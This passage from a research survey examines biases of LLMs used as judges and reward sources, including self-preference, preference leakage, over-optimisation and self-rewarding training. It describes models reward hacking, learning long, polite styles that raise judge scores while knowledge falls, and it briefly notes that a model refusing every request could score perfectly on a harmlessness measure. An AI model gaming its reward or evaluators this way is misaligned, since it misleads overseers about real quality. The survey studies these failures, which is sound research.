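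Self-preference is a weakness specific to LLM judges, but the judging format also affects it. On IFEval, the open-weight judges showed much stronger self-preference when they ranked two answers against each other than when they used a rubric or scored one answer at a time.

### Recognition, familiar wording and style

Self-preference could arise because a judge recognises its own text, favours wording to which it assigns a high probability, or favours its own writing style.

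Pombal and colleagues found some evidence that judges favour their own answers because they recognise them. They asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own answers that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. This fits the correlation that Panickssery and colleagues reported, but the causation could run the other way, since a judge may be more likely to say it wrote an answer that it already considers correct.

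A simpler explanation is that judges favour familiar text. A language model usually assigns a high probability to its own outputs, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that judges overrate text they find probable, whoever wrote it. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing each judge's own answers only with other answers that were about as predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench but only 1.03 on HealthBench. Familiar wording may therefore explain most of the effect in medical conversations, but not in code.

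Style contributes too, as judges seem to favour their own answers less when the competing answers are written in a similar style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same engaging style, the self-preference of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They also fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models on one shared dataset. The resulting models had self-preferences of 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions that Meta and Alibaba had post-trained separately.

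If style matters, a judge should also favour other models that write like it. Koyama and colleagues had 12 vision-language models write captions for 4,500 images, then score the captions. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how highly each set of captions scored overall, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some also favoured models from their own family, as LLaVA-1.5 did with captions from other LLaVA models. GPT-5 was similarly lenient with GPT-oss-120B's code, with a ratio of 11.9.

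### Preference leakage

A judge may also favour a model that has learned from it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that writes training data is related to the model that later grades the result. They distinguish three kinds of relationship:

- The writer and the judge are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, either by fine-tuning or by training on its outputs.
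- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model, called a student, on each set of answers. They then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

One comparison shows how the leakage score works. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the student trained on GPT-4o's answers faced the one trained on Gemini's:

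| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| Average | 45.95% | 54.05% |

Each judge preferred its own student. GPT-4o gave its student 9.15 points more than the two judges' average score for that student, a relative increase of 19.9% (9.15 / 45.95). Gemini also gave its student 9.15 points more than the average, an increase of 16.9% (9.15 / 54.05). The leakage score is the mean of the two increases, 18.4%.

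The score measures how far two judges disagree in their own students' favour, but it doesn't show how much each judge contributes. The score could be the same whether both judges were biased or GPT-4o were neutral and Gemini strongly biased. To measure each judge's bias separately, the researchers had three people judge answers to 100 of the questions. Compared with these human labels, Gemini was the most biased towards its students and Llama the least.

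A low score is also hard to interpret. For GPT-4o and Llama, the average score across two benchmarks was −0.1% with Mistral 7B as the student and 1.7% with Qwen 2.5 14B. These judges may be fair, or they may share a preference that shifts their verdicts in the same direction.

Further tests used GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral 7B students, and changed how the judge was connected to the training data:

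| Connection between the judge and the student | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the student's training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% and 22.3% in two versions |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from a different series of the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled preference pairs, used for DPO | 5.2% |
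| The student saw four of the judge's answers in its prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The DPO result is the most relevant to synthetic preference data. The students in that test had first learned from human-written examples, and the judge only chose between existing answers. A judge can pass on its preferences through labels alone, but leakage in this test was less than a quarter as large as when the judge wrote the answers.

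Leakage was also stronger for smaller student models, for subjective questions, and when more of the training data came from the judge. Li and colleagues found no amount of judge-generated data below which it disappeared.

Recognition can't easily explain this effect. When the researchers asked the judges to identify their own students' answers, the judges were right only 30% to 53% of the time, roughly what guessing would give. Yet a small classifier trained to tell which of three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of their source. Rewriting the answers to remove distinctive style lowered the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, so a judge can evidently favour a related model's style without identifying the model.

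On pairs with human labels, telling GPT-4 in the prompt to be impartial also left its bias towards related student models about the same. Adjusting its verdicts with a separate set of human-labelled examples cut the bias by more than half.

### Judges taught by another judge

Many developers train a small judge on verdicts from a larger model because the small judge is cheaper to run. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the small judge can learn to favour the larger model's writing. They trained two copies of Mistral 7B on the same pairs of answers, one with verdicts and explanations from GPT-4 and the other with those from GPT-3.5.

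They then used pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, following prompts designed to produce errors or irrelevant content. The untrained Mistral chose the better answer 32.2% of the time, the copy taught by GPT-3.5 26.9%, and the copy taught by GPT-4 only 18.2%. But on ordinary human-labelled pairs, the copy taught by GPT-4 was slightly more accurate than the copy taught by GPT-3.5. A developer who compared the two copies only on agreement with people would have picked the one that more often chose GPT-4's worse answers.

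All three judges did worse than chance on the difficult pairs, so some of the problem is a general tendency to prefer polished but faulty answers. The gap between the two trained copies is better evidence of a bias towards the teacher. To test whether the labels alone caused the gap, the researchers kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had chosen the same answer. This narrowed the gap from 8.7 points to 5.0, so some of the bias also came from the written explanations.

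Their remedy uses a second, smaller model to filter out doubtful labels and revise the explanations to focus on serious flaws. This raised the judge's accuracy on the difficult pairs to 39.1%, so it still chose GPT-4's worse answer most of the time.

### When one family writes, labels and grades

A developer may use one model family to write candidate answers, label preference pairs and grade the finished model. The effect of self-preference depends on the step.

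Self-preference does the least harm when every answer in a comparison comes from the same model, as when Kimi K2 ranks its own answers, because a bonus given to all of them cancels out. The model may still prefer its most typical answer and miss errors in its own work. The bonus also still matters in a filter with a fixed pass mark, where it can lift an answer over the mark.

When a pair mixes answers from different models, a judge's preference for its own model family can decide the label, just as a preference for longer answers can. A reward model trained on many such labels would learn to reward that family's style.

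Grading with a model from the same family can then hide this bias. In the worked example above, GPT-4o and Gemini each picked their own student as the winner, so a developer who used only one of them would not have seen the disagreement. Zephyr's MT-Bench score has the same weakness, because GPT-4 both labelled the preference data and graded the answers.

An unrelated judge would help, but developers can't always tell which models are unrelated. Many companies don't disclose their training data, and models from different companies may have learned from the same model's outputs.

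### Whether people have a similar bias

None of these experiments had people judge their own writing against someone else's, so they don't show whether people would be fairer.

People can still favour a familiar style, as the native speakers did in the study of Japanese emails. They may also react to information about who wrote a text. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) is about how LLM judges are affected by labels that attribute an answer to the judge itself or to another model. It cites research on how people and LLM judges both rely on labels.

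Differences in preference among human annotators partly cancel out across a panel, but a single LLM judge applies the same preferences to every comparison. Those preferences can also match the style of one of the compared models very closely, because the judge is that model or was used to train it.

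## Experiments that train models on judges' preferences

A judge's bias matters for training only if it affects the trained model, and some biases may not. For example, a developer can remove most position bias before training by having the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the verdicts. The most direct test is to have people and a judge label the same pairs, train one model on each set of labels, and ask people which model's answers they prefer.

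### Human and AI labels on the same answers

Lee and colleagues ran this test on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They took their human labels from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic published, with about 92,000 comparisons of summaries and over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model that had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning, labelled the same pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

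For summaries and helpful dialogue, human evaluators ranked the models' answers from best to worst. The table shows how often the first model in each comparison won:

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
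| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In the direct comparisons, neither 50% nor 52% differs reliably from an even split.

The adjusted figures estimate how often each model would win if both answers were equally long. For summaries, the adjustment removes more than half of each trained model's advantage over the starting model. The starting model's summaries averaged 132 characters, compared with 164 after training on AI labels and 161 after training on human labels. Some of the extra length may have been useful, but using a judge instead of human annotators did not reduce it.

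For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each answer separately as harmful or harmless. They rated 64% of answers from the starting model as harmless, compared with 76% from the model trained on human labels and 88% from the model trained on AI labels. This agrees with the result of Constitutional AI, but the measure ignores helpfulness, so a model that refused every request could score 100%.

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. They were right 74.2% of the time on summaries, compared with 79.3%, and 67.8% of the time on helpful dialogue, compared with 76.0%. Yet the final models did equally well. Part of the accuracy gap may come from habits of the particular annotators, since the test labels came from the same datasets as the human training labels.

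A weak judge also produced useful labels. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled the summaries itself, it agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position after the answers were swapped. The model trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time. After the length adjustment, it won 59% of the time, the same as the model trained on the large judge's labels.

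Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers helps explain this. If a verdict depends only on position, the averaged label is close to 50–50, which trains the reward model to score the two answers about equally.

The April 2026 survey by Liu, Shi and Sun still cites this experiment as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summarisation and dialogue. Lee and colleagues found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the judge's labels as biased estimates of human preferences, and reports better results from correcting them than from simply mixing them with human labels.

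### Labels with human-like noise

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, wanted a cheap substitute for human feedback that would reproduce what happens when developers train on the real thing. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, had it answer 10,000 instructions, and collected three sets of preference labels:

- Crowdworkers compared the answers.
- GPT-4 compared them, using a single prompt at a temperature of 0.
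- A pool of 13 simulated annotators compared them, using GPT-4, ChatGPT and Davinci003 with various prompts. The researchers then flipped 25% of these labels at random.

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three people about 65% of the time, close to the 66% for another person. But its labels were much more consistent with each other than people's were. A single human label differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4's labels and 43% for the noisy pool's.

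The researchers trained a reward model on each set and optimised against it with increasing strength, using methods that included PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With human labels, the win rate rose at first and then fell even as the reward kept rising, a pattern called over-optimisation. Labels from the noisy pool reproduced this pattern, but GPT-4's labels did not. Under GPT-4, best-of-1,024 sampling looked much better than PPO. Under human labels and human evaluation, PPO did better, winning 55.1% of comparisons with Davinci003, while best-of-1,024 won 50.7%.

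The random flips caused most of the over-optimisation. Adding them to the single GPT-4 prompt produced it, while using the pool of 13 without them did not. Of the flip rates tested, 25% was the lowest that caused over-optimisation.

Random labelling errors cancel out only in a large enough dataset. With 10,000 pairs, a feature can appear by chance in several wrongly labelled winners, and the reward model then learns to reward it slightly. Strong optimisation favours answers with many such features. A consistent judge makes fewer random errors, so the reward model learns fewer of these chance associations.

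A single judge may therefore largely avoid one weakness of human labels, random error. But the simulated annotators had similar stylistic preferences to people. People chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%. For answers with lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. The simulated annotators also favoured the first answer and outputs from their own underlying model, which Dubois and colleagues regard as biases specific to simulated annotators.

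The researchers also had people compare some of the finished models with Davinci003:

| Training with PPO | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| Human labels | 55% |
| Labels from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| No preference training | 44% |
| Labels from the noisy pool | 43% |

GPT-4's labels gave about half as much improvement as human labels. The five-point gap is only about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain. The noisy pool gave no improvement, though its labels were only somewhat less consistent than people's. Human disagreement may therefore contain useful information that random flips lack.

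### Why the same judge can miss over-optimisation

When a judge supplies the labels, over-optimisation can occur because the reward model predicts the judge's verdicts badly or because those verdicts differ from what people want. Grading the finished model with the same judge can reveal the first error but not the second.

A simple example shows the second. Suppose people judge an answer only by its length L, in hundreds of words, and score its quality as 4L − L². The training judge adds 2L to that score, and another judge adds L.

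| Length of answer | Quality to people | Training judge's score | Another judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 200 words | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 300 words | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Training first lengthens the answers from 100 to 200 words, which makes them better by every measure. It then lengthens them to 300 words because the training judge's score is still rising. At that length, people rate the answers no better than the starting model's. The training judge's score rises at both steps, while the other judge's score rises a lot at the first and stays the same at the second. Using a different judge for evaluation reveals the whole problem only if that judge doesn't share the bias. Preference leakage can also hide the problem, if the evaluating judge favours models trained on a related judge's labels.

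GPT-4 supplied both the preference labels and the evaluation for AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 curves. The curves show that the reward model kept predicting GPT-4's preferences well under strong optimisation, but not whether people would have seen the answers get worse. People tested the GPT-4-trained model at only one point in training, so that test doesn't settle the question either.

Lee and colleagues' direct method used the judge's score as the reward, without a separate reward model. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length, to those produced using a reward model trained on the same small judge's labels. The direct method avoids the reward model's errors, but the judge's own biases still enter the reward.

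### Models that judge their own answers

The risk of over-optimisation seems greatest when a model repeatedly trains on its own verdicts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. They kept a judging example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had, so human rankings shaped the judge from the start.

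In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and judged each answer three times, giving it a score out of 5 each time. The researchers averaged each answer's scores, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The new model then wrote and judged the answers for the next round.

In the table, round 1 is the model before any training on its own verdicts. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last two columns give scores on tests with known answers.

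| Round | Win rate | Average length (characters) | Agreement with human rankings when judging | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Factual questions (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% | 60.3% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% | 57.7% | 31.9% |

The win rate doubled, but the answers became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. In their own blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, they also found a growing advantage over a baseline trained only on the human-written answers. This makes it less likely that the gain came only from GPT-4's preference for the new style, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length, which can also sway people.

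The model became slightly better at judging, even though none of the new training pairs were examples of judging. Its scores on tests with known answers mostly fell. Besides the two scores in the table, it lost 4.4 points on a test of difficult science questions and 1.7 points on a test of common-sense completion, while its score on a broad knowledge test stayed level. Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as roughly maintained and note that the training prompts had little to do with these skills. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) adapts the method to mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of its reasoning.

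*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) addresses both the growth in length and the judge's limited improvement. The model has a third task, which is to compare two of its own judgements of the same answer and choose the more accurate one. These choices become preference pairs that train it to judge better. To curb length, the researchers also change how they pair answers, preferring the shortest of those with scores near the top and rejecting the longest of those with scores near the bottom.

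The researchers started from Llama 3 8B Instruct and ran four rounds with and without the third task, using the length rule in both versions. GPT-4 judged the comparisons behind the win rates below, which are statistically adjusted for length.

| Round | Self-rewarding: win rate | Average length (characters) | Meta-rewarding: win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 25.5% | 1,943 | 25.5% | 1,943 |
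| 1 | 26.9% | 1,983 | 27.9% | 1,949 |
| 2 | 30.4% | 1,940 | 32.7% | 2,001 |
| 3 | 34.9% | 1,967 | 35.5% | 2,064 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 2,005 | 39.4% | 2,003 |

Answers grew by only about 3%, while the win rate rose by 10 points in one version and 14 in the other. Self-judging can raise a model's score without making its answers much longer. GPT-4 still did the grading, so some of the gain could come from other features that both models favour. The researchers also had to know about the length bias before they could write a rule to counter it. When they trained the model to judge, they found that it favoured longer judgements too, and had to add a second filter.

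*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for a related procedure, in which the reward is the log probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The procedure never prompts the model to rate the answer, so the guarantees don't cover the judging in these two experiments.

### Judge scores against tests with known answers

In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined whether models that score higher with an LLM judge also do better on other tests, as they should if preference training makes models better in general. They built SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks of knowledge, instruction-following and safety, with 152,380 test items that have known answers. The judge's scores came from Arena-Hard-Auto, in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4.

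They started with three models fine-tuned on example answers, then trained each one further with DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset that GPT-4 had labelled. The table shows each score before and after this second stage:

| Data used for the first stage | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
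| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The judge's score rose for all three models and more than doubled for two of them, but knowledge fell in all three by more than the margin of error. The changes in instruction-following are too small to interpret, and safety improved substantially only for the Magpie model.

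These results don't show that GPT-4's labels caused the loss of knowledge, because Feuer and colleagues did not train the same models on human labels. Preference training on human labels can cause similar losses. Yuan and colleagues cite the InstructGPT team's report that some test scores fell during RLHF. The algorithm also matters, since some alternatives to DPO did better in Feuer and colleagues' experiment.

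In the first stage of training, dataset size and prompt variety best predicted results on SOS-Bench. Only the Arena-Hard score did not follow this pattern. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' verdicts do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction-following.

Their own comparison of benchmarks supports a milder claim, that human preferences also differ from tests with known answers, though less than the judge's do. Across eight leading models, the judge's Arena-Hard scores had correlations of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two sets of such tests. Human votes on Chatbot Arena had correlations of 0.68 with HELM and 0.65 with LiveBench. HELM and LiveBench had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, the gap between people and the judge could be partly chance.

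To find out what the judge's verdicts depended on, Feuer and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for an overall preference and separate preferences on five criteria. One small model, trained on Magpie data and then with DPO, scored 67.8 overall, where 50 means equal to the older GPT-4. It scored 73.9 for completeness and 72.8 for style, but only 54.4 for correctness, 51.0 for safety and 17.0 for conciseness. The researchers call this kind of improvement, in which a model gives long, polite and didactic answers to every prompt, "stylistic reward hacking".

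They then altered that model's answers in one respect at a time and measured how much of its score it lost:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

GPT-4o-mini penalized sarcasm about seven times as heavily as a factual error. It may have missed many of the errors rather than detecting them and giving them little weight, and each answer contained only one. People might also dislike an obnoxious answer more than an error they didn't notice, but nobody asked them to judge the altered answers. The reason makes little difference for training, because a model trained on such verdicts is rewarded far more for an agreeable tone than for checking a fact.

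### A self-judging software agent

A judge's errors should do less harm when an independent test decides whether the work succeeded. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* with agents that fix bugs in real software projects. Each agent, a Qwen3 model with 14 or 32 billion parameters, made eight attempts at a task. An attempt scored 1 if it passed the project's own tests and 0 if it failed.

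Training depends on how an attempt's reward compares with the average of the other seven. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the agent learns nothing, even when one attempt came close. The researchers therefore had the agent compare its failed attempts in pairs. They told it to judge how each attempt had searched for and investigated the bug, and to ignore writing style and confidence. The agent could see a correct solution while judging, but not while working on the task.

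The researchers fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these choices and converted them into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15:

reward = test result + bonus or penalty

A failed attempt can therefore earn at most 0.15, and a pass still earns 1. If the best of eight failures earns 0.15 and the other seven average −0.02, the best one now has an advantage of 0.17 instead of none.

The table shows the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug-fixing on real projects:

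| Agent | Training steps | Test results only | With self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 270 | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | 400 | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| 32 billion parameters | 270 | 34.4% | 35.5% |

Self-judging also improved average results on two other benchmarks in all three settings. Random bonuses of the same size left the smaller agent at 30.9% after 270 steps, so the content of the verdicts mattered. The gains are modest, and the reported spread covers repeated evaluations of each model but not repeated training runs.

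Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues gave 200 of the agent's comparisons to another model, Kimi K2.5, and measured how well the two agreed. The average F1 score was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training, but the agent kept improving. For the smaller model, the advantage over training on test results alone grew from 2.2 points at 270 steps to 2.6 at 400.

Lower agreement with Kimi doesn't necessarily mean that the agent judged worse, since Kimi can be wrong too. If the agent did judge worse, the cap on the bonus limited the damage, because the agent could never gain more from its own judgments than from passing the tests. There is no such limit when a judge supplies the whole reward.

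The agents learned from rankings. In preliminary trials, the researchers also had the agent score all attempts in a group from 1 to 5 or check each attempt against a rubric. Neither method clearly improved results, but the researchers did not tune them.

### Who evaluated the models, and on what

Whether judges' labels look safe for training depends heavily on the final test:

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Final evaluation | Tasks | Result |
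|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | People or PaLM 2 | People | Summaries and dialogue | AI labels equal, or better on harmlessness |
| Dubois and colleagues | People or GPT-4 | People | General instructions | Human labels five points ahead |
| Yuan and colleagues | The model itself | GPT-4, the researchers and fixed tests | General instructions, knowledge and reasoning | Preferred more often; most fixed test scores lower |
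| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The model itself | GPT-4, adjusted for length | General instructions | Preferred more often |
| Feuer and colleagues | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and fixed tests | General instructions, knowledge and safety | Judge's score higher; knowledge lower |
| Wu and colleagues | Software tests and the model itself | Software tests | Fixing bugs | One to three points better |

Only the first two experiments trained comparable models on human labels. The others can show that a model got worse on some measure, but not that human labels would have prevented it.

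The first two experiments had different results on whether human labels have an advantage, perhaps partly because of who evaluated the models. Dubois and colleagues used one small pool of crowdworkers both to label the training data and to judge the results, so the model could learn the tastes of the people who later graded it. Lee and colleagues took labels from older datasets, whose annotators were probably not the people who evaluated the models, so their human-labelled model had less opportunity to learn its graders' tastes. The tasks also differed, and a short summary leaves less room for differences in content and style than an answer to an open instruction.

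Human evaluation can also miss weaknesses that people and LLM judges share. If both prefer longer answers, people will approve of a model that has learned to write them. The equal win rates that Lee and colleagues found are good evidence that PaLM 2's labels were an adequate replacement for human labels on those tasks, but much weaker evidence that either set of labels rewarded the right qualities. The evaluators also ranked the answers, and experiments by Bansal and colleagues suggest that this may favour models trained on rankings.

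Lee and colleagues also chose which version of each model to evaluate. For each model, they took four high-reward checkpoints saved during training, had an LLM compare their answers with the starting model's, and read a dozen examples themselves before picking one checkpoint. They also removed stray symbols that both models had begun adding to the ends of summaries during training, possibly through reward hacking. These precautions are sensible for a developer, but they mean that the equal results describe models that people had checked and cleaned up. A pipeline with fewer checks could do worse with either kind of label.

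## Tests of ways to make judges' feedback more reliable

Developers can try to correct a judge's verdicts before training on them, and a correction that works also helps show what caused the fault. If a bias disappears when the judge sees one answer at a time, it depends on seeing two together, whereas a bias that persists through every change of prompt probably lies in the model. Human labels can correct only the faults that people don't share with the judge.

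### Changing the prompt and swapping the answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine strategies on five judge models. The strategies included a minimal prompt as the baseline, swapping the order of the answers, a rubric with five criteria, reasoning before the verdict, voting, and several combinations. The tests used 400 pairs from MT-Bench, 200 from LLMBar, and 375 built to isolate particular biases. In most of those 375 pairs, neither answer was better, so an unbiased judge should call a tie.

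The bias score is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias. The largest bias was towards markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, over plain prose with the same content. It ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Position bias was at most 0.04, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie, so order could have a larger effect on ordinary pairs.

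Two people also judged 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample is tiny and because, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people favored lists about as much as reward models did.

The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human labels on MT-Bench:

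| Judge | Minimal prompt | Swapped answers | Reasoning first | Rubric, reasoning and swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The best result, 71.0%, corresponds to a kappa of 0.549. Three gains remain statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons: those from the combined strategy for Claude and Gemini Flash, and from reasoning first for Claude.

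The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, even though its preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The gain seems to have come from steadier verdicts, as 12.5% of Claude's verdicts ended as ties under the combined strategy, compared with 32.8% with swapping alone. Asking for reasoning first reduced the preference for markdown, to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but most of it remained. No strategy reduced the bias towards length in every judge.

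Soumik had judges compare each LLMBar pair in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts conflicted. This lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11.1 points, since one answer in each LLMBar pair is always better and every tie therefore counts as an error. The drop matters less for training data, because a developer can discard the tied pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 62.3%. If its order-dependent verdicts were right about half the time, roughly 22% of its verdicts depended on order, and about 80% of the others were right. Discarding the ties would then leave a smaller but more accurate dataset. Swapping the answers can't catch a judge that prefers the worse answer in both orders.

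### Why a larger panel adds little

A panel of different models should cancel out each model's quirks if their errors are independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this independence among nine judges from seven model families. In the main tests, the judges decided how two short texts relate, for example whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

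The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

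| Dataset | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Effective votes, judges | Effective votes, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on MNLI. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. About half of the wrong labels on those items were "contradiction", although it was the right label for only 16.5% of the dataset. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when they used the correct answers. On pairs of chatbot answers from RewardBench, the panel was again worth only about two independent votes.

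People's errors were more independent, which fits Lambert's rule that human data is noisy but has little bias. The comparison favours people somewhat, because answers are scored against the majority view of those same annotators. It also covers reading tasks, where annotators have less reason to share a preference for long or well-formatted answers.

A panel can still be useful when a developer doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels better than the average single judge. A panel also dilutes any one member's preference for its own outputs, but adding members does little to reduce errors that most models share.

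### Training a judge on pairs with a known winner

Judges may need better training instead of more votes. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned judging into a task with known answers by building 22,000 pairs of answers without human preference labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer had a wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary requests, a model produced the rejected answer by altering the request and answering the altered version, so the answer was plausible but did not suit the original.

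The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a judge that wrote out its reasoning and chose between two answers. The reward was 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. To counter position bias, they put each pair of answers into the same training batch in both orders. In another version, the judge earned the reward only if it was right in both orders.

The 70-billion-parameter judge improved from 65.7% to 72.9% on pairs with a correct and an incorrect answer, but only from 65.9% to 66.3% on votes by Chatbot Arena visitors. Learning to spot errors barely brought its verdicts closer to people's preferences. A judge with 8 billion parameters gained about four points on both. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from noise or bias in the human votes rather than from the judge's mistakes.

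The next table shows how training affected the small judge's position bias, on pairs with one correct answer:

| Version of the small judge | Right in both orders | Verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| Trained on one order of each pair | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Trained on both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| Rewarded only for being right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% |

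Showing the judge both orders of the responses did not make its verdicts more consistent than showing it one. Rewarding consistency helped, but more than a quarter of the verdicts still depended on the order. The 70-billion-parameter judge, trained on both orders, changed 21.9% of its verdicts when the order was reversed.

Whitehouse and colleagues also used the same pairs to train a judge that rates each answer separately, which rules out position bias. They rewarded it for giving the better answer a higher score. The small rating judge ordered 53.8% of pairs correctly, gave equal scores in 9.4% and got the rest wrong.

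The rating judge's initial score is much higher than the best ranking judge's 43.9%, but the ranking judge's figure gives no credit for verdicts that changed when the answers were swapped, even though each was right in one of the two orders. With half credit for ties and changed verdicts, the rating judge scores 58.5% and the ranking judge 58.3%. Changing the format removed the position bias without making the judge better at telling the answers apart. The ranking judge also made fewer definite errors, 27.4% of pairs compared with 36.8%, because swapping the answers exposed many of its doubtful verdicts. A developer could discard those pairs before training.

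### Information that the verdict leaves out

A judge may also process the right information and still choose the wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues saw judges describe a flaw correctly and then prefer the flawed answer. In September 2026, Mukherjee and Sitaram looked for such information in the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the human label from these activations, without changing the judge.

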